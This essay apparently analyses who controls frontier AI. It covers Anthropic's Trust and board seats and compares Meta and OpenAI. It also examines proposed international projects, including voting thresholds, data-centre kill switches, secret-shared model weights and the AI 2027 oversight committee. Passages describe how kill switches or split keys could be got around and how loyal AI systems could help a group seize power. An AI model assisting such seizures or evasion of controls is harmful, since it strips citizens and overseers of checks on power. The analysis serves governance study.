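The Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and the founders elect the other three, but the trustees can freely choose only three of their four directors. The fourth holds a "designated" seat. When the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. The Trust's majority may therefore depend on how the employees vote.

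A group that elects most of a board can lose its majority by leaving a seat vacant. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. For about five months, the Trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors. The blogger loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly.

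Anthropic's original terms also let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers called this a failsafe. The charter that loops examined in October had no such override, and converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. The override was therefore presumably in a trust agreement that Anthropic hadn't published. Outside shareholders now hold only 49.9% of general voting power, so they have little chance of changing the terms against the founders' wishes, at least in votes decided by that power. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

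This is more worrying if the danger comes from the founders than if it comes from a rogue group of trustees. Employees could block the founders in some disputes, but the 2023 crisis suggests that staff who admire their leaders and own shares may not want to.

It's also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board. The Trust is entitled to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but it could stop them only through its directors.

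### One founder with most of the votes

Meta has a much simpler structure. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore replace directors who disagree with him, even if every other shareholder opposes him.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation | The Trust elects four, with a check on one of them, and the founders can elect the other three | Zuckerberg can elect all of them |
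| Who chooses the controllers | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees choose one another, and the founders hold their share by right | Nobody, since he owns the shares |
| When control would lapse | No set date | No set date for the Trust, and when too few founders remain for their share | When he gives up enough of his shares |

A dispute like OpenAI's could hardly happen at Meta, because the person who runs the company also has the votes. That person already has full formal control, though staff and customers can still leave. At Anthropic, at least four founders have to agree before they can use their joint share, and the trustees can elect directors who will oppose them. This seems a real improvement on control by one person. But the companies differ in so many other ways that it would be hard to tell from their behaviour how much difference sharing control makes.

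### Boards that still need other people

None of these arrangements looks permanent so far. OpenAI restructured in 2019 and again in 2025, and Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 and again for its public offering. Both companies changed their rules largely because they needed money and investors could ask for different terms.

Suppliers can have influence without votes for the same reason. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, both in shares that carry no vote on general matters. But Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after 30 September, and its supplier contracts govern when it can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that these terms don't show that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its job offers did much to reverse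 the board's decision.

No AI company's board has yet held a decisive AI advantage. If one did, it might no longer need investors, suppliers or most of its staff, and an attorney general would have much less power over it. The pressures that brought Altman back and kept OpenAI's nonprofit in charge would then be weak. The rules in force at that point could last much longer than the company's earlier ones.

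The instructions given to the AI systems would then matter more than the share classes. Claude's constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes rather than to any individual, which should favour a board over an executive who tried to ignore it. That would help only if the model could identify the official process, and in a dispute over a vacant seat or a contested dismissal, each side would probably give it a different account.

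## Proposed voting rules for a shared AI project

If the leading governments ran an AI project together, it would have no government above it, so its voting rules would matter more than any company board's. Researchers have drafted several sets of rules for sharing control of advanced AI. All are still proposals, so the best way to test them is to work out which members could pass or block which decisions.

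### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan is MacAskill's, written for Forethought in January 2026. Nine countries would found the project. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China could join more easily later.

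Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Other countries that did the same would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap access to the project's AI, some of its equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| The United States | 52% |
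| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies and individuals would get profits but no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Setting the fundamentals of the alignment target, releasing model weights or deploying a model would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

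According to the overview in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), these numbers are meant to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. MacAskill is tentative about the whole plan and has become more hesitant since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

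### Who could pass and block what

With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide any ordinary question alone. It couldn't pass a major decision alone, but it could block one, because everyone else together would hold only 48%. Any four founders could also block a major decision, since only five would be left to support it.

The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a decision without other countries. If one of the smaller founders with an average stake (about 1.9%) disagreed, the other eight would have 65.1% and would need votes from outside the group.

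These figures assume that every share carries a vote. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds.

| Which equity carries votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | 100% |

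The last row could apply too, because MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of the countries in good standing wouldn't be members.

Other governments could keep the American share of the vote below two thirds by together buying slightly more than 1% of the equity. But the project would sell its shares in stages, so if unsold shares carry no vote, the United States would start with two thirds regardless of who bought shares later. The timing of the sales isn't on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could presumably delay them and might still have two thirds when the members chose the first alignment target.

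The only check left would then be the founders' separate count, in which the United States would still need five of the other eight. However, the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits this requirement and requires only two thirds of the votes. It also adds to the list of major decisions, including which countries are in good standing and any amendment to the treaty. With companies holding the 23%, the United States could amend the treaty without a vote from anyone else.

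This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence and expects many of his specifics to be wrong. It would be easy to fix by restoring the founders' count or by capping one member's votes, as Intelsat's permanent treaty did at 40%. But it shows how a small change in who buys shares could give a single member control of a shared project.

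A harder problem is deciding which decisions are major. The alignment target counts as major only in its "fundamental aspects", so somebody has to decide which aspects are fundamental. If the members treated that as an ordinary question, the United States would decide it. The great powers claimed a similar right to decide which questions their veto covered under the UN Charter.

A deadlock before the first deployment would leave the target undecided. After that deployment, the United States or any four founders could keep the existing target in force.

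### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill adds two physical safeguards to the voting rules because he worries that the United States might take over the data centres once the project has AGI.

One is a set of kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to the switches. If each leader could use one alone, New Zealand could halt the entire project, although it couldn't stop a deployment by voting against it. MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept this. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If each founder owned the chips in its own territory, the United States would still have half of the project's computing power even if the allies destroyed all their chips.

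The other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of what is needed to decrypt them, so that any six could do so together. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on the fact that six points determine a curve whose equation has six unknown numbers, just as two points determine a straight line. The project would make one of those numbers the key and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could then work out the equation and find the key, but five would learn nothing about it, because every possible key would still fit their points.

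This protects stored weights well, but chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Whoever controlled the building might be able to copy them at that point, and the other founders' points would give them no control over the copy. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

### Leverage at the deadline

MacAskill's deadline for permanent terms is five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. His definition of AGI is so demanding that the five years might not begin until the project was close to superintelligence.

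By the deadline, the allies might have lost much of their leverage over the chip supply chain. MacAskill considers a world in which the economy doubles every year, which would make it 32 times as large after five years. A country growing that fast could probably have built its own chip industry by then. The kill switches would help only if the project had installed them in every new data centre, and the split keys only if it had used them for every new model.

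The United States would also be in a strong position if the talks failed. It would keep its majority if the interim terms continued, and it would keep half the data centres if the treaty lapsed. The AI companies that MacAskill suggests as contractors are also mostly American.

The allies would benefit more from a different default, under which the founders' permission to use the weights expired on the deadline and six founders had to unlock the models again. Any four could then hold out for better permanent terms. They might use that power selfishly, and the rule would fail if the United States had a secret copy of the weights, but it would at least give the strongest member a reason to negotiate.

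In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out two drawbacks of a fixed end date. Developers can use the time beforehand to prepare a rush, as South Carolina's slave traders did before 1808, and outside interests know when to lobby. Finke recommends setting up an organisation at the start and, when the period ends, having it set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A similar body could draft the permanent terms for MacAskill's project, so that the members who gained from delay weren't the only ones writing them.

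### Would a coalition of democracies resist authoritarianism?

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy alone. Each country will fear that the others might disempower it, so it will demand checks and balances. And the median democratic leader probably won't want to be an autocrat.

The fear seems real but mostly one-sided, since eight of the founders would have reason to fear the United States, which has little reason to fear them. The concessions they could win depend on what they could threaten. MacAskill suggests that they could withhold chips and chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, and that they would do better if they formed a bloc before negotiating. He adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United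 States. That makes the plan easier to sign, but it also means that the checks are weak.

Leaders also have to believe that the danger is close. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity than as the start of an intelligence explosion. In that case, he expects cost-sharing to matter more in the negotiations. But he also thinks a joint project is more likely to exist if leaders take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, so its members might be more frightened than governments in general.

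Even strong checks of this kind, like the vetoes in Chile's junta, would protect the members from one another rather than protecting their citizens.

The argument about the median leader works only if the median leader decides, but under MacAskill's rules the American president decides every ordinary question. If any one leader has a 10% chance of wanting to be an autocrat, as in the earlier illustration, the risk on those questions is 10%, the same as it would be without the other eight leaders. Over four presidents, the chance that at least one wants to be an autocrat is 34%. Major decisions are much safer, because the chance that the president and at least five of the other eight leaders all want to be autocrats is about 4 in 100,000.

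That tiny figure depends on leaders' wishes being independent, but democracies often swing in the same direction at the same time. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a bad period, in which each leader has a 55% chance of wanting to be an autocrat, and that otherwise the chance is 5%. Each leader's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that a majority of the nine want to be autocrats rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%. A president could also win over leaders who had no such wish but depended on American protection or trade.

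In their Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. This supports starting with those countries rather than with the whole world. It is weaker evidence about their leaders, since the respondents were ordinary citizens. Nearly a third of voters is also enough to give an aspiring autocrat a substantial base of support.

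They also argue that the largest gain in moral diversity comes from moving away from one-person rule. Expanding representation from one person to a hundred million is a hundred-million-fold increase, while expanding it from there to the whole world is less than a hundredfold increase. But nine leaders would still cast the votes, so the project would reflect their citizens' diversity only to the extent that those leaders represented it.

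MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix each country's voting power in advance. If votes followed population, a country could take over by creating digital citizens or raising children in artificial wombs faster than anyone else. They admit that fixed votes could become badly out of proportion over time. Fixed votes would make the group harder to capture, but they would also preserve the power of whoever was strong at the founding.

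### Allies with a voice but no vote

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a looser arrangement, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. His main model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and got different levels of access according to what they paid.

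Belfield considers giving the partners votes but expects the United States to refuse, since it could face gridlock or be outvoted. He thinks the American government would more likely make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners. The partners could object or leave.

He still ranks this partnership above both a private project and a purely American one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, though he ranks it last for feasibility. He argues that allies who are paying will insist on seeing evidence, which makes it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in secret. An adversary would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would have to persuade several governments to support it.

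The proposal's weakness is that the allies would lose bargaining power once they had paid. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, under American security, so an ally that left would lose both its access and the money it had contributed. Britain was in a similar position over the atomic bomb, and Belfield himself notes that the United States shut Britain and Canada out after the war. An ally's threat to leave would be most effective before the clusters were finished.

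In the same paper, Belfield also describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Installing them in the partnership's clusters would replace consultation with a veto for each party, which is presumably why the United States might object.

### Vetoes for a company and its government

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, rather than a government-owned project. People and governments all over the world could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies. Bostrom thinks this might prevent extreme concentrations of power, partly through "a kind of dual veto". The company decides what to build and sell, but the government can forbid it, so a product stays off the market if they disagree.

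That is a fairly safe default for a single product, but the two veto holders might not stay independent. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares, so that they will oppose any attempt to seize the company. Those shares would also give officials a reason not to use the government's veto. He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly, and suggests embedding officials in the company or holding regular meetings with a government task force. Working more closely would make it easier for the two sides to take power together.

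Shareholders might not be much of a check either. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each, a second class has ten, and a third, which might go to founders, has a thousand. He chose the numbers only for illustration and would like votes to be widely spread. But if one person held one in every thousand shares, all of the third class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, that person would win any vote by 1,000 to 999.

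Bostrom argues that his plan is more equal than an American national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. The comparison treats every share as equal, so the result could differ for voting power.

His version of the kill switch is better specified than MacAskill's. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but five couldn't. Cutting the connection would also stop the data centres, so nobody could evade the switch by disconnecting them. The host government would still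 have the buildings, so the system would depend on hardware that nobody there could alter.

Bostrom intends his plan for the period before full superintelligence and hopes that AI advisers will help people design whatever comes next. He sets no deadline for replacing the plan.

### A veto each for the United States and China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent superintelligence from being built until it is safe, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from both American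 and Chinese inspectors.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

In this plan, the ban stays in place if the two countries deadlock. As long as both obey it, neither gets a decisive AI advantage, so giving each a veto reduces the risk of lock-in more here than in a project already building AGI. The ban could still become a frozen compromise, because the treaty has no end date and a government that was behind in AI might refuse to lift the ban even if research eventually made superintelligence safe.

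The Council could also change the treaty for everyone. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. If the United States and China were still the Council's only members, they could exempt a joint project of their own and keep the ban on everyone else. A country that objected could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first.

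The veto would also hinder enforcement. The Council would rule on violations by consensus, so either of the two could block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting any member take "protective actions" against a country that is building superintelligence, including military strikes, without waiting for a ruling.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a report in July 2026 called for a deal among the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would still continue towards superintelligence, but slowly, over perhaps a decade. If none of them pulled far ahead, there would be no single project for a group to control.

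### The committee in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, puts a much smaller group in charge. In one of its two endings, the United States merges its leading AI projects and builds a superintelligence that obeys an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. America's allies have no share in control. Earlier in the story, the Five Eyes countries get useful information and limited access to an older model, mainly to build goodwill in case of a conflict.

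The story ends happily, with the committee releasing the AI to the public and rapid growth following. But nothing outside the committee makes its members behave well. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that a group in this position could use loyal AI systems to stay in power without regard for the law, the public or even its former allies.

The superintelligence in the story gives the committee extremely good advice on how to achieve the committee's goals. In a real committee, the members' goals would sometimes conflict. If each member could consult the system privately, the most ambitious one could ask how to get rid of the others. If the system gave advice only when the committee formally voted to request it, a member who wanted to take over would have to plan it without superhuman help.
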